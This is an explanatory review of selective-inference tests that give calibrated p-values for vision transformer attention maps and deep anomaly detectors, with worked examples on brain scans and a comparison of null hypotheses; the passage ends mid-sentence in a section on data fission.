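# Statistical tests for attention maps and anomaly detection in deep models, and what calibrated p-values require

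## Attention maps, anomaly scores and p-values

A trained neural network can mark part of an image or flag a whole input as abnormal, and people then act on the result. Statistical tests for attention maps and anomaly detection measure how surprising such a finding would be if it came from noise alone. They belong to selective inference, the branch of statistics for questions that a person or an algorithm chose after looking at the data.

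Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer*, trained a network to tell brain scans with a tumour from scans without one, using 700 images of each kind. An attention map, drawn from the network's internal computation, shows which areas of a scan weighed most in its answer. The obvious way to test whether a bright area on the map is noise is to compare its pixels with the rest of the scan. This test gave a p-value of 0.000 to three decimals, seemingly overwhelming evidence, both for a scan with a tumour and for a scan without one. But the test used the same pixels that the network had processed to pick the area, which statisticians call double dipping. After a correction for how the area was picked, the p-value for the tumour-free scan rose to 0.801, while the one for the scan with a tumour stayed at 0.000.

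### From patches to a map

The network here is a vision transformer, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). It cuts the image into square patches of a fixed size, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), adds information about the patch's position, and passes the sequence through a transformer, an architecture built for text, which processes the patches as if they were words. An extra vector, the class token, starts out the same for every image, and the final classification depends only on its value after the last layer. In the standard simulation of Shiraishi and colleagues, an image of 16 by 16 pixels is split into 64 patches of 2 by 2 pixels, so the transformer processes 65 vectors, including the class token.

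In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from all 65 vectors. The network computes these attention weights separately for each image, and each vector's weights are positive and add up to one. A layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. With eight layers of four heads each, a single image produces 32 tables of weights, each 65 by 65, which still have to be turned into a picture.

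Shiraishi and colleagues compute attention maps by adapting attention rollout, a method from *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020). Rollout averages the heads within each layer, accounts for the residual connection that carries each vector past the attention step unchanged, and combines the layers in sequence. This gives each patch a score that estimates how much it contributed to the class token. The scores are then arranged on the patch grid, enlarged to the size of the image and rescaled to run from 0 to 1 to form the attention map. The attention region is the set of pixels whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, 0.6 in the simulations.

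Because of the rescaling, the highest score on the map is always 1, so practically every image has an attention region, even pure static, and the existence of a region is not evidence of anything. The map is also an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses the terms "information flow" and "influence" only for what the rollout calculation encodes, not for the exact course of the network's internal states. The map also does not depend on which class the network predicts, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes when comparing rollout with other methods. A bright patch therefore contributed to the decision but did not necessarily count in favour of "tumour".

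### Three kinds of anomaly score

The anomaly detectors in the later sections learn what normal data look like and give a new input, or each of its pixels, a score that is higher the less it resembles normal data. They mostly learn without abnormal examples, which are rare in practice and may never recur in the same form.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Miwa, Shiraishi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Test for Anomaly Detections by Variational Auto-Encoders*, use a probabilistic version trained only on normal images, such as brain scans without tumours, so it should rebuild ordinary tissue well and tumours badly. A pixel's score is the absolute difference between its original and rebuilt values, and the pixels at or above a threshold make up the anomaly region. *Statistical testing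 on generative AI anomaly detection tools in Alzheimer's Disease diagnosis* (2024) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the errors on healthy test images. About one healthy pixel in twenty exceeds that threshold, so pixels are marked as anomalous in healthy people's images too.

*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (Thanh, Vinh and Duy, 2026) adds a statistical test to the anomaly detector Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description). The detector uses a network to map each input to a point in an abstract space, and training gathers the points of normal examples closely around a centre. An input's anomaly score is its point's squared distance from that centre. Since the entire input gets a single score, the detector can flag a scan as anomalous but does not locate the anomaly.

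When the inputs are simple, an anomaly score based on distance to the nearest normal examples needs no training. The version tested in *Statistically Significant k-Nearest Neighbors Anomaly Detection by Selective Inference* (Niihori, Katsuoka and colleagues, 2025) is the logarithm of the distance from the new input to its k-th closest normal example, minus a small term that offsets the choice of k. When k is above 1, a single outlier among the normal examples cannot make a similar input look normal. Raw pixel distances are a poor guide for images, so Niihori and colleagues measure distance between the internal features of a network pretrained on a different task.

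Whatever score it uses, a detector flags an input or region when the score crosses a threshold. People often set that threshold from the scores of normal data. This gives a rough estimate of how often normal inputs will be flagged, but it doesn't give a p-value for the particular input or region that was flagged.

### The parts of a test

A test needs a model of the noise, and the usual one in this literature treats the observed image as an unknown true image plus Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The true image can be anything, but the size of the noise and its correlation between pixels must be known beforehand or estimated from separate data. Shiraishi and colleagues set aside 100 tumour-free scans to estimate them.

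The null hypothesis is a precise statement that any apparent effect is due to chance, and the test tries to reject it. For the attention region, the null hypothesis is that the true pixel values have the same average inside the region as outside it. This hypothesis is about pixel averages, so rejecting it does not by itself establish that the region contains a tumour. The test statistic is a number computed from the data that tends to lie far from zero when the null hypothesis is false. Here it is the observed average inside the region minus the observed average outside, divided by the standard deviation of this difference due to noise. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the observed one.

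Suppose each of an image's 256 pixels has independent noise of standard deviation 1, and somebody chose a region of 25 pixels before seeing the image. The difference between the average inside the region and the average outside it then has a standard deviation of √(1/25 + 1/231), or about 0.21. An observed difference of 0.5 is about 2.4 standard deviations from zero. Noise alone produces a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 1.8% of the time, so the p-value is 0.018. This calculation depends on the region being fixed before anyone sees the image. If the network picked the region from the same image, the same calculation gives what is known as a naive p-value, such as the 0.000 for the tumour-free scan. The corrected figure of 0.801 is a selective p-value, which compares the observed data only with data that would have led the network to the same choice.

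The person running the test picks a significance level α in advance, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at or below α. The type I error rate, which several of the papers call the false positive rate, is the share of true null hypotheses that the test rejects, and power is the share of false ones it rejects. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a test that never rejects makes no type I errors but has no power.

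A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there is only noise, so it cannot be the probability that the mark is noise. Miwa and colleagues come close to describing their p-value that way. For the doctor, 0.801 means that noise would readily produce a contrast like this one in a region chosen this way. It does not mean that the patient has an 80% chance of being healthy, and it does not rule out a tumour, because a test can lack the power to detect a faint one.

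### Valid and calibrated p-values

A p-value is valid if, under the null hypothesis, it falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes this as small p-values occurring no more often than they would in a uniform draw between 0 and 1. Rejecting at 0.05 then gives a type I error in at most 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true.

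Validity only caps the type I error rate, so a valid test can have very little power. For example, a procedure that always returns a p-value of 1 is valid. The Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of candidate hypotheses, is also valid but can be very conservative. In *Statistical Test for Explainable AI*, Takeuchi counts 2ⁿ possible regions in an image of n pixels, which is more than 10⁷⁷ for 256 pixels. Hardly any p-value remains significant after multiplication by a number that large. In simulations by Shiraishi and colleagues, a Bonferroni test kept the type I error rate below 5% but had far less power than the selective test in every setting they tried.

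A calibrated p-value satisfies the condition with equality, so under the null hypothesis it is uniform between 0 and 1 and the type I error rate equals α. *Bayesian Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis of Multiple Test Procedures Under Dependence* (2024) calls a test conservative if its p-values tend to be larger than uniform ones and liberal if they tend to be smaller. The Bonferroni test above is conservative, while the naive test is liberal and therefore not valid. Thanh and colleagues require equality for a p-value to be valid, so they use "valid" to mean what "calibrated" means here.

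When the null hypothesis is true, a calibrated p-value is uniformly distributed, so it is as likely to land between 0.00 and 0.05 as between 0.80 and 0.85. The selective p-values that researchers have shown for individual tumour-free scans vary accordingly: 0.801 for the attention region, 0.668 for the autoencoder of Miwa and colleagues, and 0.78 and 1.00 in Takeuchi's slides. The higher values are not better results. Each comes from a single image picked as an illustration, so they can't be used to judge the error rate, which takes many images to measure. Even if the method works perfectly, about one scan in twenty should have a p-value below 0.05 when the null hypothesis holds.

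In machine learning, "calibrated" more commonly describes a classifier's confidence. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 80% of the scans to which it assigns an 80% probability of a tumour do contain one. This depends on how common tumours are among the scans, whereas the calibration of a p-value concerns only cases where the null hypothesis is true. A network with well-calibrated confidence can still highlight regions whose naive p-values are invalid.

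### A short history

Statisticians have worried about double dipping since at least the 1940s, according to *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), but a practical remedy for a widely used selection method came much later. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2013; published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2016) dealt with the lasso, a form of regression that chooses variables by setting many coefficients to exactly zero. It showed that a set of linear inequalities describes all the data that lead the lasso to the same choice with the same signs, which made the corrected p-value computable. *Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) obtained exactly uniform p-values for several related methods. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Neural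 Network-based Image Segmentation by Selective Inference* (Duy, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2020; presented at NeurIPS in 2022) brought the approach to deep networks. It tested whether the object and background that a network identifies in an image really differ in brightness. *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region* (Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi, 2023) covered saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels in convolutional networks. Both methods relied on the networks being piecewise linear. Attention is not piecewise linear, so the vision transformer test of 2024 needed a new way of computing the p-value. *Statistical Test for Attention in Transformers for Images and Time Series* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to time series such as recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The test for Deep SVDD, a one-class detector (one that learns a description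 of normal data alone), appeared in September 2026. Takeuchi is an author of all these deep-network papers except the last, whose corresponding author, Duy, worked on the others, so most of the evidence for these tests comes from one circle of collaborators.

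## Choosing what the test asks

Tests for attention maps and anomaly flags use several different null hypotheses, and a p-value is evidence only about the hypothesis being tested. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) show how much the choice of null hypothesis matters when testing whether a feature of the data is relevant. In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. One coin alone gives no information about the outcome, so the null hypothesis is true for a test that looks only at that coin. But anyone who knows the second coin can work out the outcome from the first, so the null hypothesis is false for a test that takes the second coin into account. Raskutti and colleagues advise against swapping methods or benchmarking them against each other unless the methods are known to target the same null hypothesis.

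### Brightness inside and outside the region

In symbols, with μᵢ for the true value of pixel i, M for the attention region and |M| for its number of pixels, the null hypothesis of the vision transformer test is

(1/|M|) Σ μᵢ (over pixels in M) = (1/|Mᶜ|) Σ μᵢ (over pixels outside M).

Miwa and colleagues test the same equality for their autoencoder's anomaly region.

Once the region is fixed, the network no longer appears in the formula. Suppose two networks highlight the same 25 pixels of the same scan, but one bases its classification on those pixels and the other on a corner of the image. The null hypothesis is the same for both, though their selective p-values can differ because the correction depends on how each network picks its region. The hypothesis that Shiraishi and colleagues test concerns pixel intensity, so rejecting it does not show that the network relied on the region. They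 nevertheless present their test as a way to use attention as evidence about the network's decision-making.

It does not show disease either. In a made-up example, a healthy scan has 256 pixels, half of them white matter with a true brightness of 12 and half grey matter with a true brightness of 10. Each pixel has independent noise of standard deviation 1. The region consists of 25 white-matter pixels fixed in advance, so selection does not affect the test. The true average is 12 inside the region and about 10.89 outside it, where there are 103 white-matter and 128 grey-matter pixels. The true difference of 1.11 is about 5.3 times the standard deviation of the observed difference, which is 0.21 as before. An observed difference of this size has a p-value of about one in seven million. The p-value and the rejection are both correct, because the true averages differ, even though the scan contains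 no tumour.

A healthy scan can therefore have unequal averages, so a tiny p-value on one need not be a false positive. Both Shiraishi and colleagues and Miwa and colleagues call the small naive p-values of their tumour-free scans false detections. This assumes that the averages are equal in a brain without a tumour, although their statistical model allows any true image. Different tissues have different brightness, so exact equality would be a coincidence in most real scans. The naive p-value is still invalid, but a healthy scan cannot prove it. For the same reason, the share of healthy scans on which a test rejects equality is not its type I error rate. Measuring that rate requires images whose averages are known to be equal, such as simulated ones with the same true brightness everywhere.

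The test can also miss a real lesion. Suppose every healthy pixel has a true brightness of 10, and a 4 by 4 pixel lesion has a rim of 12 pixels at 11 and a core of 4 pixels at 7. The lesion's average brightness is (12 × 11 + 4 × 7)/16 = 10, the same as its surroundings. If the network marks exactly these 16 pixels, the null hypothesis is true, and a calibrated test at the 0.05 level rejects it only 5% of the time. That is no more often than if there were no lesion, even though the core is three noise standard deviations darker than healthy tissue.

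### Other weights and filters

Miwa and colleagues point out that their method covers far more than a difference in averages. It can test any null hypothesis of the form

η·s = c,

where s is the true image, η is a list of weights, one for each pixel, that may depend on the selected region, and c is any constant. This includes comparisons made after an image filter, such as a blur that replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Shiraishi and colleagues likewise describe the plain average as a choice made for simplicity.

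This works for both examples, up to a point. For the lesion, the weights could compare the rim with the core. The true difference is then 4, with a noise standard deviation of √(1/12 + 1/4), or about 0.58, so the test would almost always detect it. For the healthy scan, c could be set to 1.11, the ordinary contrast for that region, instead of 0, so that the test checks for an abnormal contrast.

But the analyst has to choose the rule that turns a region into weights before anyone sees the image, since trying ten filters and reporting the smallest p-value would be another selection. The analyst also has to know the ordinary contrast for any region the network might pick. Some natural comparisons, such as the variance of the pixel values (a simple measure of texture), do not fit the linear form because they involve squares. For this reason, Thanh and colleagues used absolute differences instead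 of squared distances in their Deep SVDD test. Absolute differences become linear once the test also conditions on their signs. Whatever the weights, the hypothesis is about the image, not the network's output.

### Comparison with normal examples

A different way to deal with ordinary contrast is to compare the input with other normal inputs, which have that contrast too. In the test of Thanh and colleagues, the null hypothesis is

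s_test = s_ref,

where s_test is the true signal of the flagged input and s_ref is the true signal shared by a set of normal reference examples. The test statistic adds up the absolute differences between the flagged input and the average of the references. Since the equality covers every pixel at once, a rejection means that the signals differ somewhere, without saying where.

The model assumes that all normal examples share the same signal, so it treats any variation among healthy people as noise. The noise covariance comes from a separate set of normal examples, so it can account for this variation if the variation is roughly Gaussian. Otherwise, an unusual but healthy anatomy can produce a small p-value.

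Thanh and colleagues warn against reading their p-value as "a universal probability of anomaly or a measure of semantic abnormality". It measures only how surprising the difference in raw input values is, given that the detector flagged the input. For example, brighter lighting changes every pixel in a photograph of an undamaged machine part, but mounting the part the wrong way round may change only a few. The detector and the test can also give different results because Deep SVDD measures distance in its learned space and the test measures distance between the inputs themselves. The nearest-neighbour test of Niihori and colleagues uses a narrower reference. Thanh and colleagues describe its null hypothesis as the input having the same underlying signal as its k-th nearest normal neighbour, which is also selected using the data.

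Conformal tests, the subject of a later section, drop the noise model. Their null hypothesis is that the new input is exchangeable with the normal examples:

(X₁, …, Xₙ, X_test) has the same joint distribution in every order.

A rejection means that the new input did not come from the same source as the normal examples. Under the Gaussian model of Thanh and colleagues, the null hypothesis of exchangeability is equivalent to equal signals, because independent inputs with the same noise distribution are exchangeable exactly when their signals are the same. Without that model, exchangeability concerns the whole population. A healthy person with a rare anatomy belongs to the population, so the null hypothesis is true for that person and flagging the scan is a type I error. Being healthy implies this null hypothesis as long as the new scan was collected in the same way as the others, but a scan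 from a new machine can break exchangeability with no disease present.

### Attention as explanation

A doctor may instead want to know whether the network used the highlighted region to reach its answer. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention can show this. Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), found that attention weights in text classifiers often correlated poorly with other measures of importance. They also searched for very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. If such weights exist, they argued, the original ones cannot meaningfully explain the prediction.

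Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search detached the attention weights from the trained parameters that compute them and treated each weight as if it could vary freely. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the alternative weights did not perform as reliably as the learned ones. They also argued that an explanation does not have to be the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarizes their position as saying that attention provides "an" explanation, not "the" explanation. The 2025 paper agrees with them, and supports its own use of attention by removing the most-attended sentences of a legal case and checking whether the prediction changes.

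*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) calls the question contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly dealt with classifiers, not with models that generate text. But the standard of evidence has become clearer. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) separates plausible explanations, which make sense to an expert, from faithful ones, which identify what the model uses. On this view, looking at attention weights without changing the model or its input cannot establish what caused the output.

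Recent experiments with models that answer questions about images show that a model can depend heavily on an image region and still get it wrong, which is why the distinction is needed. In *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026), a model answered 83.8% of a benchmark's questions correctly. Hiding the image regions with the most attention cut this to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions cut it only to 77.7%. This is strong evidence that the model's answers depended on those regions, but it concerns one component of one system and does not carry over to every attention map. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether the shape of the attention map predicts whether an answer is correct. Its attention features explained at most 8% of the variation, even though the models needed attention to work. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) reports cases in which attention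 located the right region but the generated text described it wrongly.

Chung and Laletin (2026), in *Regularizing Attention Scores with Bootstrapping*, acknowledge the debate and test a more modest claim. They feed the network an image without structure, made by resampling the original's pixels or by drawing random ones with the same average and spread in each colour channel. For an attention score Aᵢ, the null hypothesis is

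Aᵢ(original image) has the distribution of the scores A(structureless image).

A rejection means the network gives this part of the image more attention than structureless input would typically receive. This concerns the network's internal computation, unlike a comparison of brightness, but it doesn't show whether the attention affected the output. The baseline also describes an image that is noise throughout. When Chung and Laletin inserted a square of noise into an ordinary photograph, the square's attention scores generally deviated from the baseline, so noise within a structured image is a different case.

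### Whether the output depends on the region

The hypothesis that bears directly on the dispute is that the network's output does not depend on the region, given the rest of the image. In its textbook form it is a statement of conditional independence,

Ŷ ⊥ X_S | X₋S,

where Ŷ is the network's output, X_S the pixels in the region and X₋S all the others. It says that someone who knows the other pixels learns nothing more about the output from those in the region.

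Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* why this form is useless for a neural network. The output is a fixed function of all the pixels, and changing any pixel changes the output at least slightly, so the null hypothesis is always false. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, if the outcome is an exact function of the features, a feature is conditionally independent of the outcome only if the function does not depend on it. The conditions exclude features that the other features determine, because those are conditionally independent of the outcome whatever the function is.

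Burns and colleagues instead ask whether the output is surprising compared with what the network would produce if something uninformative filled the region. A second model, Q, generates the replacement from the surrounding pixels. The null hypothesis is

f(X) has the same distribution as f(X̃),

where f is the network and X̃ is the image with the region replaced. Their Interpretability Randomization Test fills the region K times, runs the network on each version and computes

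p = (1 + number of replacements that score at least as high as the original)/(K + 1).

For example, if 1 of 99 replacements gives a "tumour" score as high as the original's, the p-value is 2/100, or 0.02. Since this takes many runs for every region, Burns and colleagues also propose a One-Shot Feature Test, which uses a single replacement for each region and aims to limit the false discovery rate across regions. This limit is strictly guaranteed only if the features or test statistics are independent.

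The one-shot test was applied to an image classifier. In a photograph of two impala, replacing the animal on the right sharply reduced the predicted probability of "impala", while replacing the one on the left barely changed it. The test selected only the right-hand animal, a difference that could not be found by looking at the picture. The result depends on how realistic the replacement is. In a photograph of an airship, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.970. Replacing the airship cut this to 0.052, as expected. Replacing a patch of empty sky cut it to 0.811, and the test also selected that patch, because the generated sky was unrealistic. Blanking out regions carries the same risk, since the network may react to the mask's unfamiliar appearance, so the random masks in *Decompose, Look, and Reason* are a necessary control.

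Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, let the analyst choose which other features to hold at their observed values. One can ask whether a model's output for a particular patient depends on age when blood pressure and weight are known. If C is the set of known features and j the feature in question, the null hypothesis is

f(X̃ with C and j known) has the same distribution as f(X̃ with only C known),

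where a generative model fills in whatever is unknown. A rejection means that adding the patient's actual age tends to raise the output. They also connect the test to Shapley values, a popular importance score that averages a feature's contribution over all such sets C. For an output between 0 and 1 and a significance level of 0.05, an expected contribution to one set between about −0.22 and 0.95 does not by itself support any statistical claim. A feature can have the highest importance score in a list without being statistically significant.

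In *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, Teneggi and Sulam (2024) replace pixels with concepts that a person can name, such as the size of a lung nodule. They test whether a concept is related to the output across a population, whether it is still related given the other concepts, and whether it matters for one image. The first two tests can give different results, since "stick" may be associated with the prediction "dog" but add no information once "tail" and "paws" are known. Conditional independence is a meaningful hypothesis here because a short list of concepts does not fully determine the output. Realistic values are also easier to generate for about 20 concepts than for more than 100,000 pixels.

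All these hypotheses concern the network's prediction Ŷ. Replacing Ŷ with the actual outcome Y makes the question about the disease, and ordinary conditional independence makes sense here too. *Toward Scalable and Valid Conditional Independence Testing with Spectral Representations* (2025) gives an example from pathology, in which a tumour's molecular profile may be correlated with a patient's outcome but add no information if the tissue's appearance under the microscope already reflects the same biology. Teneggi and colleagues built their test on the conditional randomization test, which redraws the feature from its distribution given the other features. If the null hypothesis is true, the real and redrawn values are exchangeable, so the real data should not stand out. Shuffling the feature is not enough because, as *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021)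 notes, a permutation test examines only whether the feature and outcome are related when everything else is ignored.

The test is valid for any test statistic, but it requires the feature's true conditional distribution, which in practice has to be estimated. *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (2026) uses a network pretrained on tables of data to estimate it. If the estimate is poor, the redrawn values can differ from the real ones even when the null hypothesis is true, and the p-value may be too small.

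The table pairs common questions with suitable null hypotheses. Each conclusion also depends on the test's assumptions and on correcting for any selection.

| Question | Suitable null hypothesis | What a rejection licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the marked region brighter or darker than the rest of the image? | The true averages inside and outside the region are equal | The averages differ, whether or not there is disease and whether or not the network used the region |
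| Does the region show a specific pattern, such as a bright rim? | η·s = c, with the rule for the weights and the constant chosen in advance | The chosen contrast differs from c |
| Does this input differ from a normal reference? | s_test = s_ref | The underlying signals differ somewhere, which need not be a meaningful abnormality |
| Did this input come from the same source as the normal examples? | The input is exchangeable with the normal examples | It came from a different source, through disease, a new scanner or something else |
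| Does this patch get more attention than noise would? | Its attention score has the distribution of scores from structureless input | The attention is unusually high, with no conclusion about the output |
| Did the network's output depend on this region? | The output has the same distribution when a realistic replacement fills the region | The region affected the output, compared with that kind of replacement |
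| Does a concept matter to the network beyond the other concepts? | The output is independent of the concept, given the others | The concept carries extra information about the network's predictions |
| Does a feature say anything new about the actual outcome? | The outcome is independent of the feature, given the others | The feature adds information about the outcome, though it need not cause it and the network need not use it |

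## Why an ordinary test fails after selection, and how conditioning repairs it

Suppose a screening program computes one number, Z, for each scan, and Z has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) when there is only noise. The analyst tests a scan only if Z exceeds 1.5, because smaller values look unremarkable. One scan has Z = 2.0. The naive one-sided p-value, which is the probability that noise alone gives a value at least this large, is 0.023, so the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

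But only scans with Z above 1.5 ever reach the test, and 6.68% of noise-only scans do. The selective p-value compares the observed scan with these alone:

P(Z ≥ 2.0 given Z > 1.5) = 0.0228/0.0668 ≈ 0.34.

The naive test rejects when Z exceeds 1.645, which happens in 5% of all noise-only scans. These scans are all among the 6.68% that get tested, so the naive test rejects 0.05/0.0668, or about 75%, of the noise-only scans it tests. To reject only 5% of the tested noise-only scans, the cut-off must be about 2.71.

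In this example, the naive test still rejects only 5% of all noise-only scans, including those nobody tested. The rate is higher among the flagged scans, which are the only ones a doctor sees. Even the overall rate rises above 5% when the analyst picks the largest of several candidates to test. The largest of 20 independent noise values exceeds 1.645 with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A network that picks a region out of an image chooses among far more than 20 candidates.

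Neufeld and colleagues simulated this problem with 90% confidence intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. When all the candidates had the same true mean, the ordinary interval for the apparent winner contained its true mean in only 0.85% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate was clearly the best, the figure was 88.8%, because noise rarely changed which candidate won. Selection therefore causes the most error when there is little or no real effect to find. The two brain scans in the first section fit this pattern, since the correction mattered only for the tumour-free one.

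The correction for selecting the largest value works like the one for a threshold, with the runner-up as the threshold. If the largest of the 20 values is 2.0 and the runner-up is 1.5, it would still have been the largest at any value above 1.5, so its selective p-value is again 0.34. With a runner-up at 1.9 the p-value would be 0.79, and with a runner-up at 0 it would be 0.046. The same observation of 2.0 is therefore weaker evidence when the runner-up is closer to it.

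### From a threshold to a network

For an attention region, the rule that decides what to test is an entire network, but the calculation can still be reduced to a single number with a restricted range. It starts from the noise model of the first section, which in symbols is

X = μ + ε, with ε ~ N(0, Σ),

where X is the list of n observed pixel values, μ is the unknown true image and ε is Gaussian noise. The covariance matrix Σ gives the size of the noise in each pixel and the way it varies together across pixels. A later section covers what happens when the noise is not Gaussian.

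For a region M, let η be the list of weights with 1/|M| for each pixel inside the region and −1/|Mᶜ| for each pixel outside. Then η·X is the observed difference in average brightness, and the standardized test statistic is

T = η·X / √(η·Ση).

If M were fixed in advance, T would be a weighted sum of Gaussian values and therefore Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the null hypothesis. The naive p-value relies on this distribution, but T no longer follows it when the network selects M, because the weights then change from image to image.

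The repair starts by conditioning on the selection event, which means comparing the observed image only with images for which the network would mark exactly the same region. These images all share the same weights, so T is again a plain weighted sum of the pixels. But the images that lead to a particular region form a complicated set in a 256-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, and the probability that an image falls in that set depends on the unknown μ.

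A second condition removes both problems. Any image can be split into two parts,

X = a + bT, where b = Ση / √(η·Ση) and a = X − bT.

The part a is called the nuisance component. It contains everything about the image except the contrast under test. The covariance between X and T is Ση/√(η·Ση), which is exactly b, so subtracting bT leaves a part that is uncorrelated with T. Uncorrelated parts of a Gaussian vector are independent, so learning a says nothing about the noise in T. The test can therefore hold a at its observed value without disturbing the distribution of T, and only a straight line of images remains:

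X(z) = a + bz.

In the earlier example, with a region of 25 pixels out of 256 and independent noise of standard deviation 1, raising z by 1 brightens every pixel in the region by 0.19 and darkens every other pixel by 0.02. Each image along the line is the observed scan with the marked region made brighter or darker relative to its surroundings and all other detail unchanged.

The truncation region 𝒵 is the set of z for which the network still marks the same region when it processes X(z). Finding 𝒵 is the hard part of the computation, and the next two sections explain how to do it for different architectures. Under the null hypothesis, T is standard normal before selection. Given the selection and a, it follows a truncated normal distribution, which is the bell curve restricted to 𝒵 and rescaled so that its total area is 1.

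The selective p-value is the share of that area at least as far from zero as the observed statistic:

p = P(Z in 𝒵 and |Z| ≥ |z_obs|) / P(Z in 𝒵),

where Z is standard normal and z_obs is the observed value of T.

The truncation region often has several pieces. Suppose the network marks the same region when z lies between 1.5 and 2.6, and also when z lies between −3.0 and −2.2, where the region is darker than the rest of the scan. The area under the bell curve is 0.0621 over the first piece and 0.0126 over the second, or 0.0747 in total. If z_obs is 2.0, the values at least as extreme are the whole negative piece and those from 2.0 to 2.6, which have an area of 0.0181. The selective p-value is (0.0181 + 0.0126)/0.0747, or about 0.41, compared with a naive two-sided p-value of 0.046.

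Code that computes this p-value should use the definition above, which is the one in the main text of Shiraishi and colleagues, because the formula in their appendix is wrong. The appendix divides the area at least as extreme as z_obs by the less extreme area instead of the total area. The result is the odds, p/(1 − p), which are 0.70 in this example and can exceed 1 in others. The appendix's bound on the numerical error of the p-value still holds, because two probabilities never differ by more than the corresponding odds.

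### Why the corrected p-value is calibrated

A number drawn from a continuous distribution falls in the most extreme 5% of that distribution 5% of the time, and likewise for any other percentage. The selective p-value is the share of the truncated null distribution that is at least as extreme as the observed statistic, so under the null hypothesis it is uniform between 0 and 1. In the threshold example, the p-value is at or below 0.05 exactly when Z is at least 2.71, which happens in 5% of the noise-only scans that reach the test.

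This argument holds the nuisance component at one value. Since the p-value is uniform whatever that value is, it is still uniform after averaging over all the values that can occur with region M:

P(p ≤ α given that the network marks M) = α.

Miwa and colleagues then add up the cases over all the regions that the network could mark. If the null hypothesis holds for every one of them, as in an image with the same true brightness everywhere, the overall type I error rate is

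P(p ≤ α) = Σ P(network marks M) × P(p ≤ α given M) = α,

because the probabilities of the different regions sum to 1. In a real scan the true averages may be equal for some regions and unequal for others. The guarantee then applies separately to each region for which they are equal: among the noisy versions of the scan that lead the network to mark that region, the test wrongly rejects a share α.

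This argument still holds when the test conditions on more than the selection, for example by also holding the nuisance component fixed. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a 90% interval built by conditioning on any finer description of the data is also valid given the selection alone, as long as that description determines what was selected.

Conditioning on less than the full selection makes the test invalid. Suppose a hospital runs the test only on scans that the network classifies as "tumour". The decision to test then depends on the predicted class as well as the region, so 𝒵 should contain only those z for which both stay the same. A doctor who tries several attention thresholds and keeps the one with the neatest region has made another selection, which can be corrected for only if the doctor followed a rule that can be written down. Neufeld and colleagues consider an unrecorded exploratory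 analysis poorly suited to this kind of correction.

### Correcting for every possible region

The Bonferroni correction doesn't require knowing how the network chose the region, but it multiplies the p-value by about 10⁷⁷ for an image of 256 pixels, which makes differences much harder to detect. The test statistic has to be about 18.8 standard deviations from zero for the corrected p-value to reach 0.05. For a region of 25 pixels, this means the average inside must differ from the average outside by about 4 times the noise in a single pixel, compared with 0.41 times if the region were fixed in advance. Much of this penalty comes from counting regions that a smooth attention map could hardly produce, such as scattered single pixels.

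Bonferroni also gives a different guarantee, which holds on average over everything that might have been selected. Neufeld and colleagues simulated selecting the top candidate from a group in which one had a true mean of 4 and the others had a true mean of 0. Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true mean 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time when noise caused a wrong candidate to be selected. The overall figure was high because the intervals nearly always contained the true mean when the correct candidate was selected.

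A doctor most needs protection when the network has marked the wrong place, which is a good reason to prefer the conditional guarantee for medical images. Neufeld and colleagues argue for this guarantee in general, but accept that the weaker one may be more realistic when conditioning would leave the test almost no power.

### Splitting the data

Researchers with many independent observations can avoid double dipping by choosing the hypothesis on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. An ordinary test is then valid, however informally they chose the hypothesis. A single image leaves little to split, because each pixel has its own unknown true value and was measured only once. The pixels held back for testing therefore contain no information about the true values of the pixels used for selection. Neufeld and colleagues make the same point about picking a winner from candidates that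 were each measured once.

A second scan of the same patient would avoid this problem. The network would mark a region on the first scan, and an ordinary test would compare the same pixels on the second. The scans would have to be aligned and have independent noise, and nothing in the patient could have changed between them. When a second scan is feasible, this is the simplest valid test, and it requires no analysis of the network.

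Data fission creates something like a second scan artificially. The analyst generates extra noise W with the same covariance Σ as the real noise, chooses a positive number τ, and makes two copies of the image:

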